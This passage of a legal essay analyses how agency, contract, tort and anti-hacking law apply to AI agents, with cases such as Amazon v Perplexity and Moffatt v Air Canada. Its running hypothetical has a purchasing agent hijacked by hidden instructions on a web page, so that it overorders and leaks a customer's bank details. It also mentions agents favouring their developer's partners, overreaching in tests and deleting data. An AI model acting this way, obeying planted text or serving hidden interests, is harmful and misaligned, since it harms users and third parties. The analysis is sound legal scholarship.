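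Even if the employer's second argument succeeds, the supplier may be able to recover its loss from Ben if he claimed authority he didn't have. If an AI agent placed the order, the employer could make the same argument, and the supplier would have no person in Ben's position to recover from. Giving software the status of an agent without the capacity to pay could therefore leave the supplier worse off than if a court treated the order as the employer's own act. Statutes on electronic contracts offer another way to bind the employer without requiring a legal agent.

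### Using agency law as a guide

Kolt avoids the problem by using agency law as an "analytic lens" to identify what can go wrong when someone delegates a task, without directly applying that law to AI agents. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't easily tell in advance whether the agent is competent, or afterwards whether it behaved ethically. The instruction doesn't specify which products to sell or what marketing is acceptable, so the agent must use discretion. The agent may also serve its developer's interests or pass work to other agents that the user never chose.

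Employers manage these problems with human agents through pay, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that is not motivated by money, acts too fast to supervise and cannot suffer a penalty. Kolt recommends making AI agents' development and operation more visible, dividing liability among the companies involved, and having AI agents serve broader social interests as well as their users'. This last aim is hard to reconcile with the duty of loyalty, because a legal agent normally works for the principal, while other laws protect the public interest.

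Kolt calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors". Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to manage them. Desai and Riedl instead treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to engineering for ways to avoid those harms and meet those goals.

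One of those means is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. A supplier's server accepts only the kinds of request its API allows. Desai and Riedl consider such limits arguably stronger than legal discipline. They are right about the 3,000 euro limit, provided somebody has put it into the ordering system. The AI agent then could not place a larger order, whereas Ben could ignore the limit and hope nobody noticed.

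Their second means is training a model to follow its users' wishes and avoid harm. In their 2025 paper, Riedl and Desai expected such training to make an AI agent with a harmless goal increasingly unlikely to choose a plan that overtly harmed its user. The PocketOS deletion is a clear counterexample, and AI agents also overreached in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Riedl and Desai's approach is most useful for the list it produces of what engineers have overlooked. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the AI agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another. It buys the $450 one because its developer has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, every API accepts it, and the user never learns of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai found no equivalent duty in computer science's usual goals of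 helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and want developers to add one. They also want AI agents to disclose whom they act for, so that sellers know who they are dealing with.

Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, uses agency law to find problems. He differs from them mainly in how much he expects existing engineering to solve, so their positions are closer than the labels "actors" and "software" suggest.

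### Developers as shadow principals

Lee (2025) also discusses the seller's deal with the developer in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*. Lee argues that a developer has persistent and extensive, though not complete, influence over an AI agent, while the software appears to act only for its user. Agency law has no good category for such a developer. Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the term "shadow principals" a few months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, and counted platforms and advertisers among them.

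The Restatement's rules for agents with more than one principal depend on disclosure. An agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each about the other and deal fairly with both. If Ben took instructions from a headset maker, he would have to say so. But the purchasing AI agent's developer might put a preference for one headset maker into the agent's standing instructions, where Dana would never see it.

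Lee would adapt agency law to cover developers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal includes reshaping the duty of loyalty to account for shadow principals. This addresses a weakness in Desai and Riedl's approach, because a developer that profits from hidden preferences has little reason to train them away voluntarily. The proposal would still have to distinguish improper influence from ordinary safety work. A developer that stops its AI agent from buying illegal goods is also overriding the user, and few people would want a duty of loyalty to forbid such safeguards.

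A large customer does not have to wait for the law to change. Dana's employer could require the vendor to disclose its commercial arrangements and promise not to favour suppliers that pay it. The vendor is a legal person, so a court could enforce the promise. Consumers who accept standard terms have much less power to demand such a promise.

### Judging the people behind the software

Ayres and Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, people might escape those rules by using AI. They propose that courts either ascribe an intention to the program or apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies responsible for it.

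"The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" describes AI programs as "risky agents", but the comparison does not make the software responsible. The paper's central rule is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A principal could not avoid a contract by saying that it didn't know what its AI agent was doing. A company that used AI for work requiring the highest loyalty, such as managing a client's money, would owe the same loyalty as if a person did the work.

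For the headset order, a court could consider whether a reasonable employer would let software place orders with a spending limit that existed only in a chat message, and whether a reasonable vendor would have tested for hidden text. It would not have to decide what the purchasing AI agent believed. Judging the employer and the vendor also answers the argument about deterrence, because they do have money and reputations to lose.

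Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents still lack the licensing, professional codes and past cases that courts use to determine roughly what a careful broker or surgeon does. Benchmarks rank models but do not set an acceptable standard of conduct. This objection is less serious against Ayres and Balkin, who assess the conduct of people. Published advice on permissions, logs and approval could help a court decide what a careful company does, although much of it is new and some is still in draft. Proving which of several companies caused the error may also be hard.

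*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reaches a similar position by separating the question of whether something is a legal person from the question of whose act the law takes its conduct to be. Courts already attribute acts and intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct counts as that of identifiable people or companies. This is in tension with comment e, because some of the doctrines they rely on require the agent to be a person. Courts would have to extend those doctrines or reach the same result by treating the software as a tool.

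Legislation could regulate delegation without settling an AI agent's legal status. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill in the US Senate, would require consumer AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users and to keep records of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review. These are also the features of a delegated actor in a company's identity system.

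*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors, goes further and proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. The agents would refuse illegal acts even when their principals asked for them. This is easy to understand as a design requirement, and it avoids the danger of an agent that is perfectly loyal to a user with criminal plans. If the duty is a legal one, though, somebody must still answer for a breach, and that responsibility falls back on the people behind the software.

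### Making AI agents legal persons

Legal personhood would remove the obstacle in section 1.04. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons". In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them, according to an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026).

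According to Desai and Riedl, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (software with broadly human-level abilities) will soon arrive and that the law should then treat it as it treats humans. An economic argument for giving it rights has some logic, because a system that could own property would have something to lose and a supplier would have someone to sue. But this works only if the system cares about keeping its property. Today's AI purchasing agent gains nothing from a full bank account, so a threat to empty the account would not make it more careful.

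Personhood could also shield the people who should pay. Suppose the vendor set up its AI agent as a legal person with 1,000 euros of its own. If the agent alone were liable for a 30,000 euro loss, the supplier would recover at most 1,000 euros, while the vendor would keep the profits from every order that went well. Naming the software as the responsible party could also obscure the responsibility of the people who built and deployed it.

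A defender of AI personhood could reply that limited companies already shield their owners, and that lawmakers could require AI persons to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Both points are fair, but a legislature could impose the same insurance on the vendor or the employer without creating a new person, and companies have human directors. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have for two thousand years acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI person with no such human would be new. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that the real problem is enforcement.

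Personhood is more attractive when nobody can find a responsible human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that both ordinary agency and guardianship, in which a human manages the AI system's affairs, fail if the principal or guardian disappears. The "orphan" AI agent might keep trading with the money in its account. The paper therefore argues that the case for a default legal status is growing. That status would give a court a named defendant, but the court would still need a way to seize the money or stop the software. A court that could do so might not need the new status, since admiralty courts already seize ships without treating them as people. The purchasing AI agent is not an orphan, because its employer and vendor are both easy to find.

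Personhood also wouldn't solve the other problems with agency. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that even an AI agent with legal personality would be unfit to serve as a legal agent as long as trainers, hosts and developers all shaped its behaviour. For example, the purchasing AI agent could owe Dana's employer a duty of loyalty and still favour its developer's partners.

AI systems may already have access to a partial form of personhood. Gervais and Nay write that under the law of several US states, AI systems can operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. Powell describes a method, proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which someone sets up a company with no individual members and puts software in control of it. The company is the legal person, so it could in principle become a legal agent while the software made its decisions. State legislatures can prevent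 this by amending their company laws.

A few US states have introduced bills that expressly bar AI from legal personhood, according to the essay in Marginal Revolution. Such a law would stop courts from using the words "at present" in comment e to recognise an AI agent as a person. It might not affect a company run by software, because the company is the legal person. A legislature that wanted to prevent both would also have to require companies to have a human member or manager.

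## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract or enters a website?

Contract law can hold a company to an order its software placed, even if the software is not a legal agent or a legal person. US drafters addressed this in the 1990s, when companies already let their computers order stock from one another, by attributing a program's actions to whoever used it. If US law governed the headset order, the supplier could begin by arguing that the purchasing AI agent is the employer's tool and that its order is therefore the employer's.

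### The US rules on electronic agents

The argument relies on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. UETA applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their behaviour.

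Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic ..." without an individual's review. The official comment calls it "a tool of" the person who employs it, so it is not a legal agent despite the name. The comment adds that people are generally responsible for the results of their tools, because a tool has no will of its own.

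Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The comment gives the example of a computer that orders goods in response to inventory data, much like the Monday paper order. The supplier still has to prove that the order came from the employer, and the comment lists cryptographic keys as possible evidence. A request that the purchasing AI agent signed with its workload key would help the supplier prove this, even if no record mentioned Dana.

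Section 14 removes the defence that nobody read the order. West Virginia's version, the Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a person, such as a supplier's salesperson.

Section 10 covers errors, and it protects people who make mistakes more than people whose software makes them. A shopper who types 500 instead of 50 into an automated shop can undo the order if the shop gave no chance to correct it. The shopper must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. This right doesn't apply if an electronic agent makes the error, which the comment calls a "system error". The employer could still avoid the order if it and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors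 and only the supplier had failed to follow it. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a narrower rule. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, so other law must settle that. A state can replace section 101's requirements with its own by adopting UETA's official text, according to slides by the law firm Goodwin Procter.

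UETA was written on the assumption that software could act only within its preset programming. But the comment to section 2 says that programs may come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts may interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise such abilities. The comment would give the employer little support for arguing that a language model is more than a tool, because it invites courts to fit new software into the definition and doesn't suggest that the people who use such software should no longer be bound by its actions.

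### A model law for unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. This newer text deals more directly with software that acts in ways its user did not expect. It is a template that has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that covers most of the likely questions.

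Article 1 covers systems that operate in a "deterministic or non-deterministic manner", so unpredictability doesn't take an AI agent outside the law. Article 5 bars a court from denying a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone does not defeat attribution.

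The word "uses" matters when an outside vendor hosts the purchasing AI agent. UETA's comment on section 9 contrasts the machine with the person "operating or programing" it, which could describe the vendor as well as the employer. UNCITRAL's guide explains that the newer text assumes the parties may rely on systems that are run by third parties and over which the parties have little control. Dana's employer uses the agent to buy headsets, so the order is the employer's wherever the software runs. The employer may have a claim against the vendor, but the Model Law leaves that to other rules.

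Attribution in this sense only identifies the person behind an output. Article 8, meant for states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, can then stop the supplier from relying on the order. Two conditions must hold:

- The employer could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the employer did not expect it.

The employer may struggle to meet the first condition. Security agencies have published warnings about prompt injection, and a company that has read them can hardly call a hijacked order unforeseeable. It could reply that the "action" is this order for 500 headsets, not the general danger of prompt injection. Article 8 does not specify how narrowly a court should describe the action, and the answer could decide the case.

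### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The second condition raises another problem if the supplier also uses software to accept orders. It is unclear what the supplier "knew" if no one there saw the quantity.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in Quoine v B2C2, decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that needed no human involvement. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside market prices. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such conditions, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The exchange's software, which was forcing two other customers to buy ether, accepted that price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

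Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. To decide this, the majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. It found that he had neither known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price nor meant to take advantage of such a mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

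The majority's test works well against a supplier who wrote hidden text to make AI agents order ten times too much, because that supplier knew the orders would be mistakes. It would help the employer much less against an honest supplier, because the programmer of an ordinary order system expects large orders and has no reason to think that each one is a mistake. Mance's test would help the employer more, since a person who compared the order with Dana's company's usual purchases might have questioned it.

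The majority also relied on both programs being deterministic, so the same input always led to the same output. The programmer's state of mind was therefore a fair guide to what the program would do. With an AI agent, the company that trained the model, the vendor that wrote the standing instructions, and Dana, who typed the request, each know something different, and none of them chose the number 500.

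### The order for 500 headsets

Under UETA or the Model Law, the order is treated as the employer's act by default, so the employer needs a legal ground to avoid the contract. That ground could be fraud, which UETA's comment on section 9 expressly preserves, or mistake. In US contract law, a party can generally avoid a contract over its own basic mistake if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party bore the risk. A court might decide that the employer took that risk by leaving Dana's limit in a chat message.

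To rely on apparent authority, the supplier would have to prove that the employer had led it to believe the AI agent could place such an order.

| The supplier | Attribution, then fraud or mistake | Article 8 of the Model Law | Apparent authority, if it covered software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted the hidden text itself | The employer can avoid the order for fraud | The supplier knew, but the employer must also show that it could not have expected the order | The supplier had no reasonable belief |
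| Honest, used to orders of 50, with a page that a criminal altered | The employer may escape, because the size suggested a mistake | The size helps the employer, with the same difficulty about expectation | The size weakens the supplier's case |
| Honest and new to the employer, with a page that a criminal altered | The order probably binds the employer | The order probably binds the employer | The supplier has little past conduct to rely on and may lose |

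In the last row, the result depends on the doctrine. Attribution protects a new supplier that could not have known what Dana wanted, while apparent authority might leave that supplier with 500 unsold headsets. A signed grant that shows the supplier the 3,000 euro limit would help the employer in every column.

### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Attribution also decides who has entered a website when an AI agent visits it. The leading US case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, and its optional AI agent, which the court calls the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how they work together:

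1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
4. Perplexity's servers send back directions for the next operation on the page.
5. The Assistant carries out the operation in the browser.

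Perplexity's computers directed the shopping, but only the user's computer exchanged messages with Amazon. According to the opinion, as quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on both the user and Perplexity's servers.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to interact with the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a short label sent by a browser, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*), which would be impersonation in an identity system.

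Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent.

### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial) against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*).

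She based this distinction on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the decision means that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that a company that keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorization.

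Applied to AI agents, the rule would let the supplier shut out the company behind Dana's agent even if she had a perfect delegation record proving that she authorised the agent to use her account. The supplier would have a veto over her choice of software, backed by an anti-hacking law with criminal penalties.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney paused it for seven days to allow an appeal, and then the Ninth Circuit put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

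### The August ruling

On 4 August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. SCC Online (2026) names the judges as Eric Tung, John Charles Hinderaker and Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion.

The panel decided the appeal on the meaning of "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the panel took access to mean entering the computer system itself. It concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. It also concluded that Perplexity had not entered them through the Assistant, because the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity.

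The Assistant could not be the one who gained access either. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", with the qualification "for statutory purposes". UETA's comment also used the word "tool" in 1999, and the result is similar, in that the law focuses on the person using the software. But in a contract dispute that rule binds the user to the other party, whereas here it protected the software's developer.

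The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The rule matters here because the CFAA has both criminal and civil penalties. On Amazon's theory, customers might have been guilty of helping Perplexity to break in just by asking the Assistant to shop. The claim under Californian law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, but it still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

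To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show it would suffer irreparable harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the panel found Amazon's evidence weak and abstract. Amazon had claimed, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer.

The panel did not overrule Power Ventures. It observed that the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it and had focused on authorization. The panel decided the Perplexity case on access alone, so it did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the platform objects. Chesney's distinction between the customer's permission and the platform's could therefore matter again in any case where the AI company itself counts as the visitor.

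### Why the location of the software matters

Suppose two companies sell identical shopping agents. One runs in a browser on Dana's laptop, and the other on its maker's cloud computers. Dana gives both the same request, and both click the same buttons. By the panel's reasoning, Dana has accessed the shop in the first case. In the second, the company's machines communicate with the shop directly, so the panel's main ground for its decision no longer applies.

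The panel expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers". It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and limited the holding to access under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon. Tort claims remain possible. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the panel assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success.

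Wilson Sonsini concludes that AI companies should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. This advice makes legal sense but is hard to follow, since many AI agents run on servers so that they can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. It also conflicts with the identity engineers' advice, because running an agent inside the user's browser session leaves the worst audit record, even though it gave the developer the best defence in this case.

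Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees that Perplexity should not be liable but criticises the ruling for identifying the visitor by where the software runs. He considers this a poor method, especially as AI agents move to their providers' computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer.

Wu would ask whom the AI agent was acting for. If the agent was following the user's directions, its provider would be presumed to have the user's right to enter the platform, wherever the software runs. The platform could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for an unrelated product. Wu takes the idea from agency law, but he treats the provider, not the code, as the party that can hold or exceed delegated authority.

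This test would treat the two shopping agents alike, which is a clear improvement, but it would be harder to apply. The platform never sees the user's instruction, and Wu expects the platform to rely on its own traffic records and on documents that the provider must hand over in a lawsuit. Mixed errands would also be hard to classify. If an agent buys the headsets Dana wanted but chooses a seller that pays the agent's developer, it has served both Dana and the developer. And if hidden text takes over the agent, the errand is neither Dana's nor the provider's, so the presumption would apparently still hold even though nobody with a right to enter wanted the visit.

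### The case since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to Yona (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that the petition called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". According to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026), the petition also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that such a ruling should not dominate an area with so little case law.

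On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, and the lawsuit continues before Chesney. In May, before that ruling, she had set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026). Perplexity could still lose on evidence the appeal court did not see, for example if Amazon proved that Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely than the record so far suggests.

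### What users risk and what platforms keep

If it is the user who enters the website, the user may also be breaking its rules. According to a footnote in the opinion, the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". In comments added to McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against those users as well.

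Such a claim looks weak against a customer with a valid password. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Wu argues that a customer's choice of software similarly concerns how someone enters, not whether they may. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers count or contractual ones do too, and Amazon had put up technical blocks aimed at the Assistant.

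Breach of contract is the more realistic risk for users. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who direct AI agents in breach of those terms, although Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done so to any user of the Assistant. A shop has a commercial reason to keep paying customers, and suing one developer is cheaper than thousands of disputes with users. Most people therefore face a legal risk that is small in practice. An employer that depends on one supplier's website has more to lose if its account is closed.

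Developers can also face contract claims. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ v. LinkedIn, in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not violate the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. To win a similar claim against a developer, a platform would need to show that the developer, and not only its customers, had accepted the terms.

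Platforms can also keep using technical blocks, such as bot detection and limits on the number of requests. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit the Assistant, but it makes it harder to base a federal hacking claim on a failed block. Developers therefore have less reason to identify their AI agents honestly, which is a problem for anyone who wants shops to recognise those agents as delegated actors.

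### Defenders and critics of the ruling

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had supported Perplexity in court alongside Mozilla and EleutherAI (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). After the decision, EFF called it right "as both a legal and technical matter" because users operate the tool. McCarthy, who had called the March order "shockingly poor", welcomed the panel's attention to the fact that the Assistant acts on users' instructions.

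Journalists and researchers also use automated tools to study online platforms, often through accounts that volunteers lend them. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in its brief that Amazon's reading of the law would threaten this work. The argument has force because the March order depended on the platform's objection, and a platform under investigation has a strong reason to object.

On the other side, the trade group News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon. Goldman recognises that website operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and that Amazon had made its wishes clear. But he expects operators to overclaim that power, and worries that ordinary people could face legal trouble if they had to check for permission before every visit. He predicts inconsistent rulings and high legal costs as courts try to decide when a software provider's help makes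 the provider itself the visitor.

The strongest criticism of the panel's reasoning is that calling the Assistant a tool does not explain why it was the user's tool and not Perplexity's, since it took directions from both. The panel based its answer on the route the messages took. That was a defensible way to read a law about breaking into computers, especially one with criminal penalties, but it gives no general rule for deciding who an AI agent's actions should be attributed to.

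Some companies have begun to avoid the question by agreeing on access in advance. Wu cites Shopify's storefronts for AI agents and a payment standard from OpenAI and Stripe, which both let shops sell through agents on negotiated terms. Amazon itself runs an AI agent, "Buy for Me", that buys products on other retailers' sites.

Dana's employer could do the same with its regular suppliers. A purchasing contract could name the AI agent, permit it to use the supplier's website and require a person to confirm any order above 3,000 euros. The permission would answer Amazon's objection. The confirmation step could serve as an agreed procedure for catching errors under section 10 of UETA. If the supplier shipped 500 headsets without waiting for Dana's answer, the employer would therefore have a good argument for sending them back.

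## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

Contract law can decide whether Dana's employer owes the supplier 30,000 euros, but it offers little to people who never dealt with the purchasing AI agent. Suppose the agent can also read the employer's customer records, because it sometimes arranges deliveries straight to customers. The agent follows the hidden instructions on the supplier's page to order 500 headsets and also send a delivery file to an outside address. The file contains the bank details of Omar, a private customer, and a thief uses them to take 2,000 euros from his account.

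If nobody can find the thief, Omar has to seek compensation from the employer, the vendor that sold the agent or the AI company that made its language model. Each of the main ways to claim it treats the agent as a different kind of thing.

| | Negligence | Strict product liability | Vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI agent is | A tool | A product | Something like an employee |
| What Omar must prove | Somebody's carelessness caused a loss that the law compensates | A defect caused a kind of damage that the law covers | A worker wronged him while doing the employer's work |
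| Who pays | Whoever was careless: the user, deployer or developer | The manufacturer, and sometimes a component maker or importer | The employer, even if it was careful |

### Negligence

Omar's negligence claim would be about people's conduct. He could argue that the employer gave the agent more customer data than it needed and let it send files anywhere, despite published warnings about prompt injection.

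In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) distinguish two ways a company can be careless with an AI agent under US law. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor it. Gabison and Xian expect courts to treat an agent's bad choice of sub-agents as a failure of supervision. Kolt would apply a similar rule to companies that design AI agents as well as those that use them.

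Negligence law normally covers only foreseeable harm, and nobody at the employer could have predicted that the agent would send this file to this address. But a court can describe the risk more generally. Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration had shown a similar leak in 2025, so that broader risk was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this reasoning can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between user and developer.

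Air Canada tried to blame the software itself in Moffatt v. Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

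The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. The chatbot only answered questions, so the case is little guide to how software that acts on outside systems would be treated. Still, the reasoning would help Omar if the employer blamed its purchasing agent.

California has put a similar rule into statute. AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It creates no new right to compensation. In California, Omar would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the employer could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Yao notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and others.

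### Vicarious liability

Suppose Ben, the human buyer, had received the hidden instruction as a phishing email and carelessly sent Omar's file to the thief. Ben was doing his job, so his employer would normally have to pay for his carelessness even if it had trained and supervised him well. Omar would have to prove only that Ben was at fault.

That is an advantage for victims, who rarely know how a company chose or monitored its staff. But the rule applies only if there is a wrongdoer. Ben owed Omar a duty of care, and a court can compare his conduct with that of a careful buyer. An AI agent owes no such duty because it isn't a legal person. A court could ask whether a careful human would have sent the file, which would fit Ayres and Balkin's rule against using software to lower a duty of care. The comparison is awkward, though, because the text that misled the agent may have been invisible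 to a human reader like Ben.

Omar may not need the comparison. If an administrator carelessly connected the agent to the customer records, the employer is vicariously liable for that human employee's carelessness. The gap is limited to cases where everyone at the employer took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm. Whether Omar or the employer should bear that loss is a policy choice. There is a good argument that the employer should, because it chose to use the agent and profits from it.

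Extending the doctrine to software could also have bad results. A company is generally liable for its employees but not for independent contractors, because it controls how employees work. Kolt cites a warning that applying this distinction too simply to AI would let operators escape liability by "failing to control the AI programs they operate". An employer that gave its agent a vague goal and never checked the results might then be less exposed to liability than one that supervised every order.

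### The vendor as agent in Mobley v. Workday

Delegation has already exposed Workday, a personnel software vendor, to liability without any need to treat its software as an employee. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

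In January 2024 the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency". He then added the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or the employers' agent. On 12 July 2024 the court let the agent theory proceed. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday and its tools their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage".

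Workday argued that it only provided a tool, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The discrimination statutes the court was applying cover employers' agents as well as employers. The court reasoned that an employer can't escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, and that the third party can be independently liable, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

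The defendant and alleged agent in the Workday case is Workday, a company, although Frankfurt Kurnit's summary suggests that its AI tools could themselves be the employer's agent. The case therefore fits the ordinary rule that a legal agent must be a person. It also shows that calling software a tool doesn't protect its vendor if the vendor has taken over part of the customer's job.

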